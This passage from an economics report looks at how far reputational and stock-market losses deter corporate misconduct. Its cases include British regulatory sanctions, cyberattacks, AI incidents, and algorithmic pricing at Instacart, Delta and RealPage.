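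Large firms also rely on employees to deal with customers, and an employee may care more about this month's commission than about the company's reputation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in India in which researchers posing as customers asked agents for advice on life insurance. The agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5 percent of the time, and commonly steered customers towards products that paid higher commissions. To protect its reputation, a firm has to pay and supervise its staff in ways that discourage bad advice, but it has less reason to do so if customers never find out that the advice was bad.

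Professional training does not guarantee honesty either. In a laboratory experiment, car mechanics were significantly more likely than other participants to provide unnecessary services, perhaps because of habits learned at work. The students in the 2011 experiment rarely overtreated anyone, but in their market overtreating usually cost the seller money. Dulleck and colleagues point out that in medicine, fixed fees can make the larger treatment more profitable, uncertain diagnoses and the fear of lawsuits push doctors towards doing more, and insurers pay the bill. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite American data from 1999 to 2005 showing that doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans once they had bought a scanner and could bill for the scans themselves. Those doctors had reputations to protect and patients who came back, but a patient with a clear scan is more likely to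 feel relieved than cheated.

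## How much does a firm lose when its misconduct becomes known?

When a listed company's misconduct becomes known, the fall in its stock price gives an estimate of what the misconduct will cost it. Stock is a claim on future profits, so investors who expect customers to leave should pay less for it as soon as they hear the news. Economists use this fall to estimate the *reputational penalty*, which is the firm's loss beyond fines and compensation. This penalty indicates what share of its margin (*s*) an exposed firm loses.

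### Estimating the loss from a share price

Economists call the method an event study. Share prices move for many reasons, so the researcher first estimates how the share would have moved without the news. She usually takes about a year of daily returns from before the event and fits a line relating the share's return to that of the whole market. The slope of the line, *β*, is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1 percent. The intercept, *α*, is the share's usual return on a day when the market stands still. If the market returns *M* on the day of the news and the share returns *R*, the abnormal return is

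*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β·M*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth £10 billion, with *α* = 0 and *β* = 1.2. A regulator announces that the company misled its customers. That day the market rises by 0.5 percent and the company's shares fall by 1.4 percent. Without the news the shares would have risen by about 0.6 percent, so the abnormal return is −2 percent, a loss of £200 million. The regulator has also ordered the company to pay a £20 million fine and £30 million in compensation. Those payments would have reduced the company's value by £50 million even without any damage to its reputation, so the reputational penalty is the remaining £150 million.

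One such calculation is weak evidence, because many shares move by 1 or 2 percent on an ordinary day. Researchers therefore average over many events and add up the abnormal returns over the few days around each one, in case the news leaks early. If the events are independent, averaging 40 of them reduces the noise to about a sixth of that for a single event.

The choice of benchmark can bias the estimated loss. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Brattle, uses the rival chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel raises AMD's share price, an industry index that includes AMD rises too, so comparing Intel with that index overstates Intel's loss. Investors can also misjudge the news. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* describes work by Ben-David and colleagues showing that the share price reaction to a corporate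 acquisition is unrelated to the value the acquisition later creates. Share price reactions to scandals are also forecasts, though they might be more accurate.

### Forty British enforcement cases

In the United States, investors may hear of an investigation, a verdict, a fine and a private lawsuit at different times over several years, so it is hard to know which day's fall in share price to measure. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying British cases. During the period they studied, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced an enforcement case only after finishing it, and gave the penalty in the same announcement. British investors almost never sue over such cases, so the announcement did not raise the prospect of further legal costs.

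Armour and colleagues began with all 341 announcements from 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 cases because the news had come out early, 7 because the regulator did not state the amount of compensation, 3 because the firm changed owners during the investigation, and 5 because other news about the firm appeared at about the same time. This left 40 cases, 29 of them at financial companies.

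In 26 cases the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage endowment policies, which are savings plans meant to pay off a home loan. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties through weak controls against money laundering, unreported share transactions, or trades that moved another company's share price.

The table shows the average results over the three days around the announcement, as percentages of the firm's market value.

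| Cases | Abnormal share price change | Fine | Compensation | Change left after fine and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |
| Customers or investors harmed (26) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Third parties harmed (14) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |

The average reputational loss is about nine times the average fine, the ratio Armour and colleagues emphasise, and about five times the fine and compensation combined. Firms that had wronged customers or investors lost 2.31 percent of their value beyond what they had to pay, and their share prices did not recover in the next ten days. Firms that had harmed third parties had no measurable reputational loss, although their fines were larger on average. The table shows a small gain for these firms, which could easily be due to chance.

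A share price might also fall because the firm has to give up a profitable abuse. That would not punish the firm, only remove profits it should never have earned. Armour and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing abuses that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with lapses that did not, such as poor protection of customers' confidential data. The reputational losses were about the same. The 26 cases may be too few to detect a real difference, but lost profits would not easily explain why abuses of customers cost firms so much more than abuses of outsiders.

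The sample is small, and the result weakens somewhat when Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had dropped. With 80 cases, the share price fall for firms that had harmed customers or investors is 1.32 percent instead of 2.62, while the figure for third parties stays close to zero. In six of the 26 cases, the company had also been late in telling the stock market important news. Investors who learn that managers kept bad news from them have reason to sell even if customers stay. Armour and colleagues do not report results for customers and investors separately, so the 2.31 percent may overstate the loss that customers alone would have caused.

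The penalty is large compared with the fines but small compared with the penalty needed in theory to deter misconduct. If the fall means that a firm permanently loses 2.31 percent of its margin, then at *δ* = 0.9, even certain exposure in the next period deters only abuses that add less than about 21 percent to one period's margin. If every customer left, that threshold would be 900 percent. Customers also had to rely on a regulator to find the misconduct, since someone who buys an unsuitable endowment policy may not know it for years.

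### Why harm to outsiders costs so little

Armour and colleagues tested a pattern that American researchers had already reported. In 1993 the economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found that corporate fraud brought large reputational losses when the victims dealt with the firm, and small, insignificant ones when the victims were the public at large. Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly studied environmental violations in 2005. The firms' market value fell by about the amount of the legal penalties, so little or none of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

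Buyers who learn that a product was fraudulent know the seller may cheat them again, but a factory that pollutes a river still delivers the same goods at the same price, so news of the pollution doesn't make its customers worse off. The earlier example of a job applicant whom an AI tool ranks unfairly is like the pollution case, since the employer who bought the tool may even be satisfied with it. Unless the applicant or a regulator can make somebody pay, the unfair ranking may cost the firms involved nothing.

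Firms can still lose a great deal by harming outsiders if the harm is severe enough. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) cites an estimate that Union Carbide's share price fell by 31.5 percent after a gas leak from its plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. That fall includes the effect of the lawsuits and compensation that investors expected, and it does not show that customers left.

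Muktadir-Al-Mukit studied 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance (ESG) misconduct by 2,309 listed US firms between 2007 and 2020. The misconduct ranged from pollution to poor working conditions and fraud. Share prices fell by 0.08 to 0.12 percent on average, less than a twentieth of the fall that Armour and colleagues measured when firms had harmed customers or investors. The comparison is rough because news items can report mere complaints, while British regulators had established the facts in the cases Armour and colleagues studied. Environmental news moved prices significantly only when the incident was severe. Social and governance news moved them more generally, although the social category combines harms to customers with harms to workers and communities.

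The fall was larger when influential media carried the news, and larger again when the incident was also severe. One would expect this if customers and investors have to hear of a harm before they can react to it. But major newspapers choose to cover the incidents they think matter most, so some of the difference may reflect the seriousness of the incident rather than the coverage. Muktadir-Al-Mukit used a commercial database's severity ratings to separate the two, but ratings can't capture everything an editor notices.

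### The dispute over cyberattacks

Researchers have many more data breaches and other cyberattacks to study than regulatory actions. A cyberattack isn't quite misconduct, because the firm is also a victim, but customers may blame the firm for failing to protect them. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 incidents at listed US firms between 2012 and 2022. The average firm lost $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Here too, losses were larger when influential outlets such as the *Financial Times* or CNN reported the attack.

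Firms lost more from a first attack than from later ones, and firms with stronger data privacy systems lost more than others. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali think that a breach damages trust most when investors had believed the firm was secure. If so, investors punish a firm more when it has a better reputation, as reputation theory predicts. But a firm that has already had one breach would then have less reason to fear another.

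*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers the same years and reaches a different conclusion. An earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), drew incidents from newswire headlines and used share prices for 119 firms. The average fall in share price was about 0.89 percent. In an ordinary statistical test, the probability that chance alone would produce such a fall was less than 1 percent, but the fall was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected the test for two biases.

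One bias arises because share prices swing more than usual when there is news. A test that estimates normal variation from quiet days treats these wider swings as evidence of an effect, although some firms rise while others fall. The other arises because the firms that attackers hit tend to resemble one another, and an attack on one can move the whole market. Their abnormal returns therefore move together, so 100 events contain less information than 100 independent ones. For example, if the average correlation between pairs of 100 events were only 0.05, the true uncertainty about the average abnormal return would be almost two and a half times what the ordinary test assumes.

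Maréchal and colleagues do not dispute the size of the fall, which they describe as in line with earlier studies, but they question how sure anyone can be that it differs from zero. With so few events, a real loss of 0.89 percent could fail their stricter test. Average losses in dollars can also mislead, because a 1 percent fall at one of the largest companies can outweigh the losses of a hundred small ones. In Maréchal and colleagues' data, the median loss was $123 million, well below the average of $309 million that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali report.

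Some kinds of attack still brought clear losses after the corrections. Data breaches cost firms an average of 1.3 percent, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2 percent. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment, had no significant effect. This is broadly consistent with the British results, since a data breach exposes customers' information while a ransomware attack may harm mainly the firm. Maréchal and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether Reuters, Twitter or another source broke the story. That does not directly contradict the findings on influential media, because the first outlet to report an attack may not be the one most people read.

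Two older studies that Maréchal and colleagues cite measured effects other than changes in share price. Lending, Minnick and Schorno found that after a breach, banks lost deposits and other firms lost sales, which is more direct evidence that customers leave. Romanosky examined more than 12,000 cyber incidents and found a median cost of only $170,000, about what a firm typically spends on IT security in a year. A firm that expects to pay so little has only a modest reason to spend more on protecting its customers.

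### What AI incidents have cost

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the highest figure for AI, an average short-term loss of 21.04 percent across five US firms. With so few firms, one very large loss can produce such an average. If one firm lost 85 percent and the other four lost 5 percent each, the average would be 21 percent. The paper also finds that firms with AI incidents had lower operating cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms. The incidents may have weakened them, but firms in trouble may also be more likely to have incidents, and investors may have been selling their shares for other reasons.

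*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that firms lost value on average, with small firms losing more than large ones. Accuracy failures caused the largest losses, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. Customers can often notice inaccurate answers themselves, whereas unfair decisions often harm people who are not the firm's customers. *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, found no consistent share price reaction to news of biased AI at ten large US technology companies, but ten companies are too few to rule out a small effect.

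A company's size may hide the cost of an incident. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that listed companies must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76 percent of the incidents. If a company is worth $3 trillion, a loss of $300 million is 0.01 percent of its value, which no event study could distinguish from ordinary daily movements in its share price. Investors may also have allowed for the risk in advance. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

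*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) offers evidence that investors anticipate misconduct. It examines US companies outside the technology industry in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shares in companies with low ESG ratings did 4 percentage points worse than shares in companies with high ratings, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for data privacy and security mattered most. If investors were reacting to the risk of future AI scandals, firms can lose value because of poor safeguards before anything goes wrong. But the ratings are only a rough measure of safeguards, and the companies had not yet been caught doing anything.

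Companies' filings also suggest that they expect some harms to cost them little. The SEC requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and omissions can lead to lawsuits. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of incidents in which AI systems failed, made errors or came under attack, but for 2 percent of incidents involving harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to news media. They studied what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, so a few companies may have left out risks that were expensive. But the gap was nearly as large within the same companies, so careless companies alone are unlikely to explain it.

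### The misconduct that nobody exposes

Event studies can measure losses only from exposed misconduct, because an overcharge that no one discovers has no announcement day and so no abnormal return. They estimate the loss after exposure but not the chance of exposure. If exposure causes the 2.31 percent loss found in the British cases and has a one in ten chance of happening each period, cheating is profitable once it adds about 2 percent to a firm's margin.

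Exposed cases probably also differ from hidden ones, which could bias the estimates either way. Regulators and journalists tend to pursue serious abuses, so the average loss in these studies may be larger than a typical abuse would bring. But firms with the most to lose have the strongest reason to behave well. If fear of a 30 percent loss keeps a company honest, nobody will observe that loss. Event studies may therefore understate how much reputation restrains those firms.

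Selection bias is a particular problem for AI. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in language model applications, found that almost 90 percent damaged the reputation of the organisation using the system. But the review covered only publicly reported failures, and unreported failures are unlikely to damage an organisation's reputation. The consultants Alfi and Cone note in *Mapping the unknown* (2026) that there is no consistent method for tracking AI incidents or measuring what they cost.

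Many AI companies also have no share price to study. Allmendinger and colleagues started with 9,001 incidents, but 6,771 of them involved no company registered with the SEC. Private companies with many incidents included Anthropic and OpenAI, which had more than any registered company except Alphabet. To measure how much private developers lose from misconduct, researchers would need to follow their subscriptions and contracts after each incident, but the developers hold most of those records.

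## Has customer backlash kept algorithmic pricing in check?

Pricing software gives a firm new ways to charge people more, and some are easier for customers to detect than others. In a *random price test*, the software randomly shows shoppers different prices for the same product to learn how many buy at each price. *Personalised pricing*, which critics call surveillance pricing, sets each person's price using data about them. With *shared pricing software*, competing sellers get their prices from the same program, which may use confidential data from all of them.

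Two friends who compare their screens can uncover a random price test. They may also notice a personalised price, but they won't know whether personal data caused the difference. If every seller in town uses the same pricing program, they can't detect its effect by comparing prices, because they both pay the higher price wherever they shop.

### Instacart's price tests

Americans use Instacart's app to order groceries from supermarkets such as Safeway and Kroger. In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose AI software runs pricing experiments, and in 2023 it began offering these experiments to retailers on its platform. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), Instacart told retailers that the software could raise their sales by 1 to 3 percent and the profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5 percent. It also told them that "End shoppers are not aware that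 they're in an experiment" and that the price changes any one shopper encountered were negligible.

Even if the tests added 5 percent to a grocer's whole margin, a generous estimate, the earlier formula with *δ* = 0.9 implies that the grocer would earn more without them if shoppers had a one-in-ten chance of finding out each period and about 6 percent of them then left for good. The tests made financial sense only for a grocer who expected that nobody would find out or that hardly anyone would mind.

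Shoppers cannot usually see the prices that other people are shown. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit newsroom, recruited volunteers to compare them. They ran tests at five stores in four cities: three Safeways in Seattle and Washington, D.C., and two Targets in Minnesota and Ohio. Four tests took place over video calls and one in a conference room. Everyone in a test chose the same store at the same time, put the same 18 to 20 items in a basket, and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. They selected pickup so that delivery costs could not affect the prices.

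The organisations received data from 437 people and analysed 193 submissions after removing incomplete or incorrect ones. About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At one Safeway in Washington, different shoppers saw a dozen eggs priced at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7 percent.

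The researchers multiplied that 7 percent by Instacart's estimate of what a household of four spends on groceries and got $1,200 a year, a figure many headlines repeated. That figure compares a household that always gets the highest prices with one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, most families would get some high prices and some low ones, which would largely cancel out.

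It is also unclear whether the tests mainly raised or lowered prices. At the Seattle Safeway, 62 percent of shoppers saw a box of crackers at the highest price, $4.89, and 8 percent saw it at $3.99. If $4.89 was the normal price, the test gave the other shoppers a discount. At the Ohio Target, nearly 63 percent saw one of the two lowest basket totals and 13 percent saw a total about $6 higher, which looks more like a surcharge on a minority of shoppers.

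Instacart replied that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, that only ten retailers took part, and that the tests used no personal or demographic data. It pointed out that shops have always tried different prices in different branches. In a statement quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*, it also argued that tests help retailers learn where lower prices matter most to customers, so they can cut prices for everyone.

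The researchers' own analysis supports the claim that prices varied at random. They compared prices by shoppers' age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. With 193 shoppers, they could have missed a modest effect.

Instacart's claim that retailers set and control their own prices fared worse. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing how large that charge should be.

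### Who made Instacart stop?

Groundwork Collaborative and its partners published their findings on 9 December 2025. This account of what followed is based mostly on Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

- **9 December:** Senator Ruben Gallego announces a bill to stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices. Over the next two weeks, at least 12 other members of Congress write to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
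- **17 December:** Reuters reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into Instacart's pricing technology.
- **18 December:** Instacart agrees to refund $60 million to customers in a separate FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions.
- **22 December:** Instacart ends all tests of item prices.
- **8 January 2026:** New York's attorney general asks Instacart for details of its pricing agreements, citing the state's new law on disclosing algorithmic prices.

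Accounts differ on why Instacart ended its item price tests. Instacart said that it had listened to its customers and that some of them had reason to question its prices. Senator Chuck Schumer took credit for the decision in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests*. Groundwork Collaborative pointed to both the public backlash and the FTC in *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

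We can't use timing to tell these causes apart, because publication on 9 December set off all of them. The best evidence would be the number of customers who stopped ordering, which Instacart has and outsiders do not. Instacart even declined to say how many customers the tests had affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

Some evidence suggests that publicity mattered more than being found out. The researchers contacted Instacart in October and November, so it knew what they had found weeks before the public did. By the time it replied, it had ended the tests on Target's prices, but it kept offering tests to other retailers until two weeks after the public learned of them.

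The FTC's involvement probably had a large influence on Instacart, which had just agreed to refund $60 million to customers to settle one FTC case and could expect a second to be expensive. Gallego's bill was a weaker threat. It would have banned prices based on personal data, so it would not have covered the tests if, as Instacart says, they used none.

Customers also had more power over Instacart than they have over many firms. Shoppers who felt cheated could immediately switch to a rival delivery app or walk to the store. Ending the tests cost Instacart little, since the retailers received most of the extra margin and the tests were only one of its services. Customer pressure may be enough to end a practice that brings in a few percent, but much weaker against one that a company's profits depend on.

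Instacart still lets retailers charge different prices at different stores, and it told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could go on testing promotions and discounts. The September study had found signs of such tests. At one Safeway, every shopper could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, making the discount look larger to some shoppers than to others.

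### What Delta changed, and what it only explained

Earlier that year, Delta Air Lines had faced a similar outcry over individualized pricing, which it said it did not use. Delta was testing AI pricing software from Fetcherr. Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, had told investors in 2024 that the airline would have a price available on a given flight "to you, the individual", and Delta planned for AI to set 20 percent of its fares by the end of 2025. On 21 July 2025, three senators wrote to Delta to ask whether it meant to charge each passenger the most that passenger would pay.

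In its reply of 31 July, Delta (2025) said it had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use any fare that targets individuals based on personal data. The software worked from aggregated data, such as total purchases on a route, and recommended both raising and lowering fares. Human analysts oversaw the recommendations. Customers could look up fares without signing in.

Delta announced no change to the software or the trial. It denied one use of the technology and kept developing the others. In a November letter, members of the House of Representatives complained that Delta had not answered any of the senators' substantive questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

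The argument depends on what counts as personal data. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that Delta did not define the term or say which data it used. Companies sometimes apply the term only to names, email addresses and telephone numbers, which would leave out a shopper's device, approximate location or frequent flyer number. An airline could also build a model from anonymous data and still show different people different fares. The brief reports that Fetcherr, in a blog post it later removed, had described using past purchases to create "a truly personalized offer". The post is evidence of what Fetcherr wanted to sell, but it does not establish what Delta used.

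The travel writer Leff accepts that Delta's system currently uses aggregated information, but still calls Delta's answer to Congress misleading. In *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (Leff, 2026), he argues that Delta told Congress what data it feeds into the software now, but had told investors how it wanted its pricing to change.

Airline passengers could not settle the matter by comparing prices, as Instacart's shoppers could, because airlines change their fares several times a day. If one traveller sees $312 at ten o'clock and a colleague sees $329 at noon, the difference is not evidence of personalised pricing. To detect it, researchers would need many people to search for the same seat at the same moment from different devices and accounts, and would then have to work out which characteristics went with higher fares.

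Delta also had less to fear from regulators. Leff points out that the Department of Transportation, not the FTC, polices airlines' unfair or deceptive practices, and that federal law overrides state laws on air fares. Delta also had more to gain by keeping its AI pricing. In August 2026 its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that AI could raise its profit margin from 10 to 15 percent, an increase Leff values at about $3 billion. That figure includes savings on maintenance, crews and fuel as well as gains from pricing, but it is much more than Instacart stood to gain from its tests.

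Eight plaintiffs have since sued Delta. TechSpot's *Delta Air Lines sued over claims it uses AI and personal data* (2026) reports that their proposed class action, filed on 1 December 2026, accuses the airline of breaking promises in its own privacy policy. *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing* (Novak, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim Delta's data goes to Fetcherr and another company, Sabre, whose systems help decide what each customer pays. Delta told Novak it had zero tolerance for discriminatory or predatory pricing, the same wording it had used with the senators. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs may obtain records that passengers could not collect themselves.

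### Could personalised prices help customers?

Personalised prices can be good for some customers. Suppose an airline has two potential passengers, each of whom would cost it $100 to carry. A business traveller would pay up to $500 and a holidaymaker up to $200. If the airline has to charge a single fare, it does best at $500, which earns it $400, and the holidaymaker doesn't fly. If it can charge them different fares, both fly.

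Now suppose there are five holidaymakers for every business traveller. A single fare of $200 makes a profit of $600, while a fare of $500 makes only $400, so the airline charges everyone $200. With personalised prices, the business traveller pays $300 more and no additional people fly. The airline gains from personalised pricing in both cases, but customers as a group gain only in the first, and passengers can't tell which case applies to their flight.

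Airlines have long separated these groups with rules that anyone can read, such as discounts for booking early. Critics object mainly to software that would guess at a person's circumstances and, for instance, charge more to someone travelling to a funeral. Leff answers that a rival airline would see a chance to profit from that passenger and offer a lower fare. This is a good argument on routes that several airlines fly, provided the passenger has time to compare them, but it is weaker where one airline dominates.

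Leff's answer also depends on the rivals setting their prices separately. Delta stressed in its letter that it files its fares publicly through ATPCO, a company that distributes fares for the airlines. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* reports that two ticket buyers sued Delta and five other airlines in November 2026, alleging that the airlines kept fares high by exchanging confidential pricing information through ATPCO. No court has ruled on the claim, which closely resembles one that American renters had already made against their landlords.

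### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment owners and managers. These landlords are its customers, and renters pay it nothing. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued the company for breaking antitrust law.

According to the government's complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and lease terms. RealPage used it to train its software and to recommend a rent to each landlord. Landlords could turn on "auto accept", which adopted the recommendations without further review, and RealPage's pricing advisers checked whether landlords were following them. RealPage also trained landlords to offer fewer concessions, such as a free month. RealPage had about 80 percent of the market for this kind of software.

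An invented example shows why pooling decisions raises rents. A landlord with 100 tenants paying $1,500 a month considers asking for $50 more. Five tenants would leave, three of them for the building next door. The landlord would gain $4,750 a month from those who stayed and lose $7,500 from those who left, so he keeps the rent at $1,500. But if one program sets rents to maximise the two buildings' combined profits, it also counts the $4,500 that the three tenants would pay next door. The buildings would then gain $1,750 a month in total, so the program recommends the increase.

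The Justice Department, which sued RealPage, quoted remarks suggesting that people in the business understood how competitors' data could help landlords raise rents. A RealPage executive told a landlord that the data might show where he could raise a rent by $50 rather than $10 that day. Another landlord wrote that he had always liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data, and added, "That's classic price fixing." The government sued over the feature he liked, and the prospect of losing customers would have given RealPage a reason to keep it.

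According to ProPublica, RealPage replied that landlords accepted its recommendations less than half the time. That is some evidence that landlords used their own judgement, but it does not show which recommendations they rejected. The figure is also consistent with landlords accepting the increases and ignoring the cuts.

### How much did rents rise?

Defenders of rent-setting software say it helps landlords keep up with the market. In *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, the Denver landlords' association AAMD points out that landlords can never recover the rent they lose each day an apartment is empty. AAMD says the software recommends raising rents when apartments fill quickly and lowering them when they sit empty, which spares landlords much trial and error.

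Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, looked for evidence of both effects. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies had adopted the software, then matched those records to rents and occupancy in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used it.

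A recession helps to tell the two explanations apart, because software that follows demand should cut rents faster than human managers do, while software that coordinates landlords should keep rents up. From 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. The landlords are therefore right that the software responds to demand, but the figures from the recovery are also consistent with coordination.

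Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Pricing that responded better to demand would not by itself explain both, but rising costs in those neighbourhoods might.

To rule this out, they estimated how renters choose between buildings, then calculated the profit margin each landlord would want under two assumptions. In the first, it cared only about profits from its own buildings. In the second, all users of a program maximised their profits together. Subtracting each margin from the actual rent gives an estimate of the landlord's costs. If the assumed behaviour is right, those costs should be unrelated to factors that affect margins but have no reason to affect costs. For users of the same program, joint profit maximisation passed this test better than the assumption that each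 landlord considered only its own buildings. They found no significant sign of joint profit maximisation between users of two different programs.

They put the resulting increase at $25 a month for each apartment in 2019. Across the 4.2 million apartments they estimate use the software, that comes to about $1.3 billion a year, although they give a figure of about $1.5 billion. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by White House economists, gives a much higher estimate of the cost of coordination: $70 a month, or 4 percent of the rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. RealPage called that analysis "riddled with flawed assumptions". Rents rose between 2019 and 2023, but by far too little to explain the gap between the estimates. Both depend on a model of what rents would have been in a competitive market, which nobody can observe.

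The effect may be small. The economist Luke Froeb and his co-authors Tschantz and Sokol, whose argument PYMNTS published, stress that apartment buildings are usually nearly full. In the example of the two landlords, the program recommends the increase because three tenants would move next door. If the building next door has no room, the landlord is unlikely to lose tenants to it and may raise the rent without any coordination, so software that pools the two landlords' decisions adds little.

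Better information alone could also raise rents, because landlords who know more about demand may choose higher prices even when each acts independently. In the preliminary paper *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to establish which rents better information could explain and which would be possible only if landlords punished one another for cutting prices. There is reasonably good evidence that the software raised rents somewhat, but the size of the increase and the mechanism are still in dispute.

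### What a renter could do about it

Instacart customers did not know they were paying different prices, but the differences were easy to understand once researchers put the screenshots side by side. Customers who objected could stop using the app right away, and a grocery order is small enough to place elsewhere.

The harm is harder for a renter to detect. If her landlord asks for $50 more and she finds that rents in nearby buildings have gone up too, she reasonably concludes that rents are rising in general. Comparing prices doesn't reveal the harm, because all of them are higher than they would otherwise have been. Calder-Wang and Kim needed 15 years of data and a statistical model to estimate the difference, and they stress that they did not detect any act of coordination.

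Even a renter who reads about RealPage can do little about it. She has to live somewhere, moving costs far more than $25 a month, and the building across the street may use the same software. She isn't RealPage's customer, so her complaints affect the company only if they persuade a landlord to give up a product that earns the landlord money. Similarly, in the British enforcement cases, firms' reputations suffered almost no damage when they harmed people other than their own customers and investors.

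### How the rent case ended

Renters and governments turned to the courts instead, where judges have disagreed about how to treat shared software. Ordinary price-fixing is illegal whatever its effects, but courts weigh the harm other arrangements do to competition against their benefits. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the judge in the renters' case against RealPage took the second approach, noting that the landlords had begun using the software at different times, had not communicated directly, and had not completely handed over their decisions. These features, which make coordination through software harder to see, also made it harder to prove illegal.

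RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. It agreed to stop its software from using competitors' private data when calculating rents, to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, to redesign features that limited rent cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

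People on opposite sides thought the settlement would change little. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords they could carry on mostly as before. A critic quoted in the Common Dreams article *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said the settlement gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". The monitor's findings and future rents will be better evidence of its effects than either forecast.

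Landlords have meanwhile settled one by one. A judge approved the Justice Department's agreement with the property manager Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). In September, two landlords in Washington, D.C. settled for $9.3 million (Brown 2026, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*). RealPage has argued that its federal settlement also resolves the states' claims, but the states dispute this (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

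The largest payment comes from the renters' own class action, in which a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, and the defendants deny wrongdoing.

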